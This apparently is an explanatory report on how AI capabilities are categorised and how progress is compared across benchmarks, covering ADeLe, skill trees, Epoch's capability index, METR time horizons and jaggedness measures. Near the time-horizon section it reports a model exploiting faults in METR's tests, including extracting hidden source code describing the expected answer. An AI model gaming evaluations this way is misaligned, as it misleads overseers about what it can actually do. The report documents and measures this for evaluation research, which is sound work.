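The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can do a level 2 item, one in a hundred a level 3 item, and one in a thousand a level 4 item. Zhou and colleagues took this pattern from statistics on education and extended it to the other scales. They leave testing it properly on real people to future work.

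The ratings can explain why a model seems able to reason mathematically on one test but not on another. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, which contains olympiad problems. On ADeLe's scales, the model's level was 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning. Typical GSM8K problems require levels of 2 and 1 on those scales, while the hard olympiad problems require about 4 and sometimes 5. The model can reason at a level between the demands of the two tests.

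Zhou and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. By their standard, a benchmark should place a wide range of demands on the ability it is meant to test and low demands on everything else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but its items varied most in how much searching through patient notes they required. An analyst who groups benchmarks by the abilities in their titles will therefore misclassify many items.

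The stronger evidence for ADeLe is that its ratings predict success. Zhou and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a predictor using the ratings gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen item the model passed than to one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across 15 models, ADeLe scored about 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on entirely new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the question's text did about as well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped much further than ADeLe on new benchmarks. ADeLe's probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with average errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 in the three settings.

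If someone rates 1,000 items from a benchmark that no model has taken, ADeLe can give a decent estimate of how many a particular model will pass. It is less reliable at predicting which ones. An AUROC of 0.75 means that in a quarter of pairs of one passed and one failed item, the predictor gives the failed item the higher chance of success.

### Do human categories fit machines?

Psychologists found the human scheme by looking at which abilities vary together among people, and AI models may not vary in the same way. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, which would be a very strange profile for a person. Test scores that are correlated in people could easily be much less correlated in AI models, and a gain on one test would then be weak evidence of gains on the others.

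Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. This justifies using a list of human abilities to measure how close AI is to a well-educated adult, however the machine works inside. The reply doesn't help much with predicting which other tasks a gain will spread to.

Zhou and colleagues accept more of the objection. They say the population of machines is too arbitrary and changes too quickly to justify copying a human structure, so they describe demands that tasks make on any mind. Two demands get separate scales if many conceivable tasks need a lot of one and little of the other. For example, predicting where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away requires level 4 in modelling other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning. Researchers can then test whether models tend to improve at both together, instead of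 building that assumption into the categories.

That reply works better, but the levels still depend on how many people could do an item. This could matter for tasks like clock reading, which is easy for most adults but has been hard for models. ADeLe covers only text for now. Its accuracy on new tasks suggests that the levels match how hard text tasks are for models reasonably well, but a version for images might not do as well.

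It is less clear how much the exact list matters. Zhou and colleagues tried other taxonomies and found that none predicted or explained results nearly as well as theirs. But in a later piece recommending the method, the ADeLe Team says the initial choice of categories is "not that relevant" provided researchers then test which ones predict each model's results. The team contrasts this approach with the OECD's capability indicators, where experts assign levels to AI systems without fitting them to experimental results.

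### Starting from the items

Analysts can also derive categories from the test items themselves, for example by grouping items that the same models tend to pass or fail. This requires no theory of jobs or minds, and it can reveal unexpected connections. Factor analysis of benchmark scores works on the same principle.

Its weakness is that the groups depend on which models are in the sample. The ADeLe Team explains that an ability that almost every model has, or almost every model lacks, creates no differences between models and so disappears from the analysis. Suppose no current model can keep track of a character's lies through a 400-page novel. Every model would fail the items that test this, and the analysis couldn't separate them from items that every model fails for unrelated reasons. If a model later learned to do it, none of the existing groups would represent the new ability.

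The other way is to build a tree of skills from the text of the items. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this in four steps. First, a language model describes the ability each item needs, without mentioning the item's specific content. Second, another program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers. Third, a clustering method splits the whole set into groups, then keeps splitting those groups until it reaches single items. Finally, a language model names each group by summarising the groups inside it.

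Zeng and colleagues add the results only after building the tree, though people sometimes describe such trees as coming from results. They then look for groups where a model does significantly worse than a chosen threshold. If a model does badly at algebra overall but well at its basic operations, the search continues down the tree until it reaches the weak part. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the items about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes.

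A model can score low on a group of tasks because of a problem with the scoring rule rather than a weakness in the model. When Zeng and colleagues applied their method to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a group about inclusive and ethical communication. Many of the requests in that group were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

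Category names can be a problem too. Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *COMPREHEND* that EvalTree's are too general to be useful. They instead pair up items and have a language model describe only what both items ask for, then pair up the descriptions and repeat. On 256 real user requests, the share of a category's description that fitted the items beneath it rose from 22.6% to 41.7%. That is a large improvement, but more than half of a typical description still didn't fit. A language model judged the fit, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the difference between them.

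*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets an item belong to several skills at once. A language model listed the skills needed for each of 9,523 items, producing 13,276 different descriptions, and a clustering program merged these into 100 skills. The researchers then used the results of 3,811 models to estimate how good each model was at each skill. Defining skills from the items' text avoids some of the problems of grouping items by results alone.

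### Scrambling the groups

Scrambling a task tree is a good way to test whether it is useful, since even a tidy-looking tree could be useless. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) did this in *SkillFocus* while improving the written instructions that an AI agent follows. Their groups, which they call capabilities, are requirements that recur across tasks, such as writing a formula in the exact cells requested. A language model identifies these from the task descriptions before the agent attempts any of the tasks.

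In each round, the researchers multiply the share of tasks that have each requirement by the agent's failure rate on those tasks, then work on the requirement with the largest product. For example, a requirement found in a fifth of the tasks with a 90% failure rate (0.18) comes before one found in half the tasks with a 20% failure rate (0.10). The system revises the instructions using evidence from tasks that have the chosen requirement and keeps the revision only if overall performance improves.

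For the scrambled version, they kept the number of requirements per task and the number of tasks per requirement, but shuffled which requirements went with which tasks. They also tried grouping tasks by overall topic and by how the agent behaved at the start. The table shows the agent's accuracy on unseen tasks after all the revisions.

| Source of the groups | SearchQA (trivia) | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMath (research mathematics) |
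|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements in the task descriptions | 80.1% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| Agent's initial behaviour | 73.5% | 66.1% | 30.7% |
| Overall topic | 61.3% | 68.9% | 25.8% |
| Scrambled requirements | 69.0% | 59.6% | 23.4% |

Scrambling lowered performance by 11.1 to 20.2 points, so it mattered which tasks were linked to which requirements. Groups based on the agent's behaviour did 6.6 to 12.9 points worse than those based on requirements. Wang and colleagues think this is because such groups describe the original agent and go out of date as its instructions improve. On SearchQA, grouping by topic did even worse than scrambling, so dividing a benchmark by subject alone may not be enough.

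This is indirect evidence about measuring progress, because the experiment tested whether groups help someone decide what to fix rather than whether they help predict the next model's scores. It also used one target model, and LiveMath had only 53 tasks for building and revising the instructions.

### One contract under all three schemes

Suppose a model gets a 12-page supply contract and a list of ten clauses the buyer requires, and has to name any that are missing. The only missing clause is the limit on the supplier's liability. The table shows where this item might go, with illustrative ADeLe ratings.

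| Scheme | Where the item goes | What it sits beside |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation (O*NET) | Lawyers, under reviewing legal documents; purchasing managers, under checking contracts against company policy | Drafting a will; approving a purchase |
| Human abilities (Cattell-Horn-Carroll) | Mostly reading comprehension, with some working memory | Questions about a short story |
| Demands (ADeLe) | Scanning 3, comprehension 3, social sciences 3, logic 2, quantitative reasoning 0 | Any item with similar ratings, such as checking a building permit |
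| Skill tree | Finding omissions in legal documents | Finding a missing signature or date |
| Pass-and-fail patterns | With whichever items the same models fail | Unknown until models take the test |

Suppose a new model catches the missing clause that every earlier model overlooked. Someone dividing tasks by occupation would record progress in law and purchasing, but would have little reason to expect any in building inspection. Someone using ADeLe's ratings would have reason to check building permits straight away. Someone using the skill tree would look at the item's nearest neighbours, which would be other omissions in legal documents or, if the benchmark had no other legal items, perhaps a recipe with an ingredient left out.

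If the item didn't include the list of required clauses, the model would have to know what a supply contract should contain, and the knowledge demand might rise from 3 to 4. The item's place in O*NET would stay the same, because a lawyer who reviews contracts does both versions. An analyst using O*NET could therefore mix the two versions and conclude that a model had gotten worse at contract review, when the tests had only stopped supplying the list.

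For a question about staffing, it makes sense to start with occupations and then rate the demands of the items in each one. For a question about what a developer should fix next, a skill tree is usually more convenient. The human ability scheme is best for comparing a model with people in general. It is least useful for this contract because contract law falls outside its ten domains.

### Tests of a good division

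Most checks on a taxonomy assess how well it is presented. *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks* (2026), which starts from job postings, has a language model grade a taxonomy on qualities such as consistent terms, plain language, a clear hierarchy and completeness. These qualities are worth having, but a taxonomy could score well on all of them and still group unrelated items. Four other tests are harder to pass.

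Different people should sort the same items in the same way. For ADeLe, five people rated samples of items. Their agreement averaged 0.83 before they discussed their differences, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.7 generally counts as good. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. All five were study authors, so outsiders might agree less. For SkillEval, three engineers judged whether 780 items needed the skills assigned to them and accepted 83.6%. Their kappa, a stricter measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance, was 0.715. They saw only the proposed links, so they could not report a skill that the system had overlooked.

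People usually agree less often on finer categories. *SkillRet* (2026) sorts written skills for AI agents into 6 major categories and 18 smaller ones. Three experts checked 200 of the skills, and all three agreed on 91.0% of the major labels but only 84.5% of the smaller ones. An analyst who wants 100 groups should measure agreement on those 100, because high agreement on six broad categories is only weak evidence of high agreement on finer ones.

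Coverage is easier to check, but people often leave it out. The analyst should report how many items fit no group, how many groups have very few items, and what kinds of work the scheme leaves out. In SkillFocus, 12 of the 89 tasks from an instruction-following benchmark had no requirement assigned. In SkillEval, 36 of the 100 skills had fewer than ten items, and 30 appeared in only one of the five benchmarks. A benchmark's size is a poor guide to how many skills it adds. BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, supplied 5,761 of the 9,523 items but added only one skill to those that three of the other benchmarks already covered. GDPval's 44 occupations are about a twentieth of those in O*NET, and OpenAI chose them partly because the work is digital.

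A division should also predict results on tasks that weren't used to make it. Leaving out random items is too easy a test, because near-copies of them remain. It is better to leave out whole tasks, then whole benchmarks, as Zhou and colleagues did, and to compare the predictions with those from scrambled groups. If the scrambled groups predict just as well, the original groups don't improve the predictions.

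Categories that people can understand may be worth some loss of accuracy. Arda and colleagues compared their 100 named skills with a system that learns hundreds of unnamed dimensions from results. The unnamed dimensions were slightly better at predicting unseen items, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.72, but the named skills were better at ranking models within every benchmark. On MATH, the scores predicted from named skills had a correlation of 0.977 with the real ones, against 0.852 for the unnamed dimensions.

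Finally, the division has to keep its meaning as new models are added. At a minimum, rebuilding it from the same data must produce the same division. When Arda and colleagues retrained their system from different random starting points, the estimates for each skill had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. The correlation for the unnamed dimensions was about zero. Even after they rotated one run to match another as closely as possible, it was only 0.10 to 0.43. A progress curve for "dimension 212" would be meaningless if the dimension measured something different after each update.

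Rebuilding scores for models similar to those already tested is easier than predicting them for a new generation. Arda and colleagues profiled 200 models that they had left out of training, using only 20 well-chosen answers from each, with an average error of about six percentage points per benchmark. But those models came from the same collection as the training models. ADeLe has an advantage in principle, since one model's ability scores don't depend on which other models took the test. But the strongest of the 15 models in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and very few of the items are at level 5 or above. Current models may pass nearly every item, and extending the scales upwards will require harder items that people can still rate consistently.

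In practice, an analyst can run this last test by fixing the groups, ratings and predictions before a new model comes out, and then scoring the model. If the analyst has to redraw the groups afterwards to make sense of the results, the old and new progress curves no longer describe the same tasks.

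## Comparing the speed of progress on different tasks

Score gains on different tests don't by themselves show which task is improving faster. If the best score in a year rises from 60% to 75% on a maths test and from 60% to 65% on a software test, the threefold difference could be due entirely to the tests, and software may even have improved more. Comparing the two requires a common scale, and only a few are available.

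### Why percentage points differ in size

Guessing is the easiest distortion to remove. A model that guesses at random scores about 25% on a test with four options per question and about 0% on a test that requires written answers. The usual correction is (score − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *c* is the chance level. This turns 40% on the four-option test into 20%.

Scores also understate progress near the bottom and top of the scale. If a task has five steps that must all go right, a model that improves from 20% to 50% on each step only improves from about 0.03% to 3% on the whole task. At the top, models can keep improving after their scores have stopped rising. According to Stanford HAI, models now reach that point within months on some tests that were meant to stay challenging for years.

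Faulty items lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. If the answer key is wrong for 10% of items, a perfect model scores about 90%, and a model that climbs from 80% to 90% may have closed the whole gap to a perfect model. The 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI reports invalid-question rates of 2% to 42% across nine widely used benchmarks, but these figures seem to rest on a misreading of its source.

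That source is *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked for questions on which strong models did no better than weak ones, then had experts check the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark. In the worst case, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. The AI Index chart also includes 9%, 23% and 31%, which are impossible as shares of 50 questions but possible as counts. The "42%" for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is therefore probably 42 questions out of 50 that a program had already picked out as suspicious.

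An earlier review had judged 88 of GSM8K's 997 questions invalid, or about 9%, and the experts found 16 more. The rate depends on what counts as a fault. Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 questions, counting errors in the automatic marking, and found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of the marking. In one case the marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Correcting faults can change models' rankings as well as their scores. DeepSeek-R1 was third from bottom on GSM8K before the earlier review's corrections and second from top after them.

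### The Epoch Capabilities Index

How much a test's items vary in difficulty can affect the apparent speed of progress even more. If the items are all about equally hard, a slightly better model may go from failing most of them to passing most of them, whereas the same improvement adds only a few points if the items range from trivial to nearly impossible.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, allows for this. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula for a model's predicted score on a benchmark:

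score = logistic(*a* × (*C* − *D*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals *D* scores 50%.
- *a* is the benchmark's slope, which is high when its items are close together in difficulty and low when they are spread out.

| Capability minus difficulty | Score if *a* = 2 | Score if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
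| −2 | 2% | 27% |
| −1 | 12% | 38% |
| −0.5 | 27% | 44% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 56% |
| 1 | 88% | 62% |
| 2 | 98% | 73% |

A model whose capability rises from half a unit below the benchmarks' difficulty to half a unit above it gains 46 points on the steep benchmark (27% to 73%) and 12 on the shallow one (44% to 56%). If capability rose steadily by one unit a year, models would take two years to get from 12% to 88% on the steep benchmark and eight years on the shallow one. Scores may therefore rise quickly because of how the benchmark is built, even if the models are improving at a steady rate.

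The same arithmetic can reverse the ranking in the opening example. If the maths test has a slope of 2, going from 60% to 75% takes 0.35 units of capability. If the software test has a slope of 0.5, going from 60% to 65% takes 0.43 units, so the software gain is larger.

Epoch AI estimates *C*, *D* and *a* by finding the values that best fit all the scores it has collected. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be harder. Chains of such overlaps let Epoch AI compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It requires at least four benchmark scores per model. Because it estimates all the values together, new results can slightly change the score of an old model that nobody has retested. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. An ECI score is therefore only meaningful when compared with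 another.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score among models without that ability rose by only 6 points a year. Small differences between models are much less certain than these trends. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, but their 90% ranges, about 159 to 166 and 159 to 165, overlap almost entirely.

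### Why the maths and software indices can't be raced

Epoch also publishes indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, but they can't be used to tell which subject is advancing fastest.

To make the maths index, Epoch keeps each maths benchmark's slope and difficulty from the general index and re-estimates every AI model's capability using only its maths scores. It does the same for software. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch adds 34 of them and refits the whole statistical model before making the cybersecurity index. It then rescales each index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as in the general index.

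Suppose that, before rescaling, capability rose by three units in maths and one unit in software between those two models. Both indices would still show a gain of 20 points, because rescaling sets the first model's score to 130 and the second's to 150 on each index.

The indices are still useful for comparing models within a subject. GPT-6 Astra's 170 in maths and 164 in software mean that its maths scores are typical of a more advanced model than its software scores are, but not that AI has progressed further in maths than in software since 2024. Epoch AI adds that the indices can reveal a one-off jump in a subject, or a company's models moving from below the typical level to above it.

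### Human working time as a common unit

Researchers can compare tasks from different fields if they measure difficulty in hours of human work. The research nonprofit METR does this with its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish much faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for far less than two hours.

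METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the time a task takes people, then

log-odds of success = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

where *β* is the success-duration slope, the amount by which the log-odds fall each time tasks double in length. METR's software tasks had an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling, or 2.0 per tenfold increase, against 0.27 per tenfold increase in Mertens and colleagues' survey of workers. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, a model with a one-hour horizon would have these chances:

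| Time the task takes people | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

Its horizon at 80% reliability would be about 12 minutes.

METR's formula is a version of Epoch's that replaces difficulty with the logarithm of human time. Epoch has to estimate difficulty from the models' own scores, whereas METR can measure human time without running a model. But METR's method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

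### METR's comparison across fields

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied this method to nine existing benchmarks. Where METR could get results for individual items or groups of items, it estimated both the horizon and the slope from them. It excluded a benchmark from the main comparison if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling, because the time humans took on a task then predicted the models' success too weakly.

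For some benchmarks, METR had only each model's overall score. A single number can't determine both a horizon and a slope, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6 per doubling and found the horizon that would produce the score. Suppose a test has equal numbers of 5-minute, 20-minute and 80-minute tasks. A 40-minute horizon predicts success rates of 86%, 65% and 35%, which average 62%. METR would therefore assign a 40-minute horizon to a model that scores 62%.

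That assumption causes little error in the middle of a test's range. If the true slope were 1.2, the 62% model's horizon would be 34 minutes. But a model that scored 90% would get a horizon of 6.4 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 2.4 hours with a slope of 1.2. METR found that the shortcut made progress look faster than it was on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems whose true slope is much steeper than 0.6. On METR's own tasks, where the assumed slope was about right, the shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method.

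Time horizons for software, maths and science questions ranged from about 50 minutes to more than 200 minutes, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, or just under two years at one doubling every four months. This agrees with METR's estimate of about two years.

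The performance of Tesla's self-driving system improved slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling roughly every 20 months. METR used a separate method for it because the average time between failures was already a meaningful measure.

The doubling times are more trustworthy than any single horizon, and some of the human times were rough estimates. For a maths contest, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how long contestants should spend on each question, partly from sitting the exam four times himself. The computer-use result depended mostly on OSWorld, a benchmark for which METR had only overall scores. The choice of fields probably makes AI look more capable than it is. Benchmark makers prefer tasks that are cheap to run and score, and these are also the easiest to train models on. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend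 mainly on skills that none of these benchmarks test.

### Two measures of difficulty that failed

Video length turned out to be a poor substitute for human working time. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on clips shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the test.

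Irrelevant footage might have hidden a stronger relationship, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which marks the parts of each video needed to answer the question. Success fell by less than one percentage point each time the length of those parts doubled, and the true effect could easily have been zero. METR's explanation is that answering a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps. Working out the colour of a car that appears once takes about the same reasoning whether the video lasts five minutes or fifty, and a person with a video player can skip ahead.

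Price also failed as a stand-in for the amount of work. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with their real fees, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with price, even though a job that pays more should usually involve more work. METR still had no explanation when it returned to the question months later. For tests like this, it recommends reporting the percentage of jobs completed or the share of the money earned instead of calculating a horizon.

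### What METR's newer figures add

In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days as measured on the old tasks, and every 131 days as measured on the new set. The confidence intervals overlap, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 although the model hadn't changed, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

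If the choice of tasks can shorten the doubling time by a fifth within one field, small differences in doubling time between fields are weak evidence that one is progressing faster than another. The gap between four months for software and 20 months for self-driving is too large for the choice of tasks to explain.

Other choices change the horizon but not its growth rate. METR averages people's times using a method that reduces the influence of very slow attempts, and an ordinary average would make tasks about 25% longer. But if every task became 25% longer, every model's horizon would too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that are proportionally larger for longer tasks are more serious because they change the doubling time. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the lengths of the other 26.

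Models have since reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 61 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 17 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

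Cheating also makes progress harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If each doubling takes 131 days, the choice of how to score cheating can change the result by about 20 months of progress.

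### Computer use after 2025

METR's 2025 comparison left open whether computer use would keep catching up. Stanford HAI reports that the best score on OSWorld rose from about 12% to 66.3%, compared with about 72% for people. By August 2026, the best general-purpose model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 86.0%, and the best system of any kind had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

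Part of that rise may come from repairs to the test. Its makers, XLANG Lab, fixed more than 300 issues, including ambiguous tasks and websites that had changed, and renamed it OSWorld-Verified. But the repairs are unlikely to account for most of the rise from 12% to 86%. The human score comes from the original version.

A score of 86% on short tasks is weak evidence of how models would do on long ones. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. The highest score on Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* in September 2026 was 46.7%, for GPT-5.5, but the official results were from June and newer models may do much better. That score is the average share of checkpoints passed, so it can't be converted into a time horizon. A model that passed nine of the ten checkpoints on every task would score 90% without completing any of them.

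The reasons for failure have also changed. OSWorld's makers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. *OSWorld2.0* reports that on the longer tasks, agents lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives partway through, guess when they should ask the user, and don't check their work. They seldom have trouble with basic control of the screen. Progress on "computer use" before and after 2025 may therefore have involved rather different skills.

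### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Epoch describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. One objection is that test scores can rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

The formula shows why. If we replace every capability *C* with *K* = e^*C* and every difficulty *D* with *L* = e^*D*, the predicted score becomes *K*^*a* / (*K*^*a* + *L*^*a*), which gives the same prediction for every model on every benchmark. The models stay in the same order, but a capability that rose in a straight line now rises exponentially. Benchmark scores can't show which version is right, because both fit them equally well. Epoch's choice of scale is conventional and convenient, but the equal steps come from that choice and not from the data.

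Time horizons and the ECI illustrate this. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, that is one doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure. The two charts are close to being the same chart with different vertical axes, although the ECI climbs steadily and the time horizon rises ever more steeply.

Reading either axis too literally can lead to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.9 hours in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026. Measured in hours, that update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On Epoch's scale, it was 5 points, or about four months of progress at the usual rate.

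Some of the acceleration that both Epoch and METR found in 2024 could come from a change in the tests, though it is hard to say how much. Benchmark makers try to build tests that separate the current best models, and many of the newer tests cover maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. If Epoch and METR changed their tests in similar ways, their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

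The objection doesn't apply to rankings, because stretching the scale doesn't change which of two models scored higher on a test. It doesn't apply to success rates on named tasks either. Saying that the best model reads 66.7% of these clocks requires no assumption about units of capability. Dates are useful for comparing speeds. The best score on the IKEA assembly test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, which is true on any scale, although a test with a different mix of items would have given a different time.

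Time horizons also remain useful for comparison if readers take them as statements about human working time. METR's results support the claim that the length of software task models can handle has grown faster than the time Tesla's system drives between failures, but not that AI's software ability has grown some number of times faster than its driving ability. The first kind of claim is enough for an employer deciding when to hand over a job.

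### Measuring unevenness

If models improve faster at some tasks than others, they may become more or less jagged over time. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a way to measure this.

They start with a *jaggedness profile*, which gives the number of standard deviations of human scores by which a model is above or below the human average on each task. They cap this number, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of the capped numbers across all the tasks. A model scores 0 on the index if it is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below.

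Their worked example uses two tasks, a maths contest marked out of 15 (AIME) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: score (human average 6.24) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Maths: standard deviations from people | +1.99 | +2.29 |
| Puzzles: score (human average 64.2%) | 41% | 75% |
| Puzzles: standard deviations from people | −1.02 | +0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

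The newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, is less jagged by this measure, mostly because it caught up on the puzzles. But the maths test left almost no room for improvement. A perfect 15 would be only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average and, with the same puzzle score, would have given an index of 1.02. The index would therefore have fallen however good the model was at maths. The maths average also comes from people who sat a demanding contest, while the puzzle average is for people in general. Compared with the general population, both models would probably have hit the cap in maths and looked more jagged.

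Morris and colleagues offer these figures only as an illustration, and they leave measuring jaggedness across a wide range of tasks to future research. That research will need to account for the cap, because it makes a model 3 standard deviations above people at one task and 30 above them at another count as perfectly even. As models far surpass people on more tasks, the index will fall towards zero, even if the models' abilities remain very uneven.

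Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for ten cognitive domains show the opposite pattern. The standard deviation across domains rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 was more uneven by this measure. However, GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, and a scale that stops at zero can't show any differences among those four.

The comparison between two tasks' time horizons depends on whether the analyst uses ratios or differences. Suppose models have a horizon of 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, and both double every four months. After a year, the horizons are 800 minutes and 16 minutes. The ratio is still 50, but the difference has grown from 98 minutes to 784.

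An analyst can avoid these problems with a cruder measure, by counting the tasks on a fixed list on which the best model still does worse than typical people. Stretching the scale doesn't change that count. The short computer tasks in OSWorld would have been counted in 2025 but no longer are. Reading clocks and the intuitive judgements in Humanity's Sixth Sense still are.

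## Testing whether tasks improve together

If models that do well at maths also tend to do well at coding and law, one score is a reasonable guide to all three. Otherwise, each task needs its own progress curve. Researchers usually check by correlating scores across many models and looking for a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across benchmarks. Nearly all find a large one, but part of it exists only because newer models are better at almost everything. Its size also depends heavily on which models and benchmarks are included.

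### Building the table

The analysis starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. The analyst has to decide what counts as a separate model, because many models come with several settings for how long they reason before answering, and people publish thousands of modified copies of popular open models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Cartography* that treating such copies as independent models makes results look more precise than they are and skews them towards the most-copied families.

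The next problem is missing scores, because testers rarely run every model on every benchmark. More than half the cells were empty in the table that Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compiled for 39 models and 14 benchmarks. The gaps aren't random either. Early models have no scores on benchmarks that didn't exist yet, and developers often stop running new models on old benchmarks. There are three common remedies:

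- Keep only the models that have every score. Krakauer did this for five benchmarks, which left 19 models.
- Calculate each correlation from whichever models have both scores. This uses more of the data, but the correlation between maths and law may then describe different models from the correlation between maths and coding. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) also mentions expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing scores from the correlations and re-estimating the correlations from the completed table.
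- Fill each gap with an estimate. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the estimate is a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. Such estimates follow patterns already in the table, so they can make benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

If two of these remedies give noticeably different answers, the table is probably too empty to support either.

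### From correlations to factors

The analyst then calculates the correlation, from −1 to 1, between every pair of benchmarks. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. A rank (Spearman) correlation only measures how similarly the two benchmarks rank the models, so it is safer when one of them is close to its maximum score.

*Principal component analysis* summarises all these correlations at once. Its first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Suppose an analyst has two maths tests and two writing tests. The table shows how much of the variation each component captures under two patterns of correlation.

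| Pattern | First component | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of tests correlates 0.8 | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.8 within a subject, 0.2 between subjects | 55% | 35% | 5% | 5% |

In the first pattern, one number per model captures nearly all the variation in scores. In the second pattern, the first component is an average of all four tests, and the second component is the maths scores minus the writing scores. Describing a model takes both numbers, because being good at maths is only a weak sign of being good at writing. The first component still accounts for more than half the variation, so a figure of 55% doesn't by itself show that one dimension is enough.

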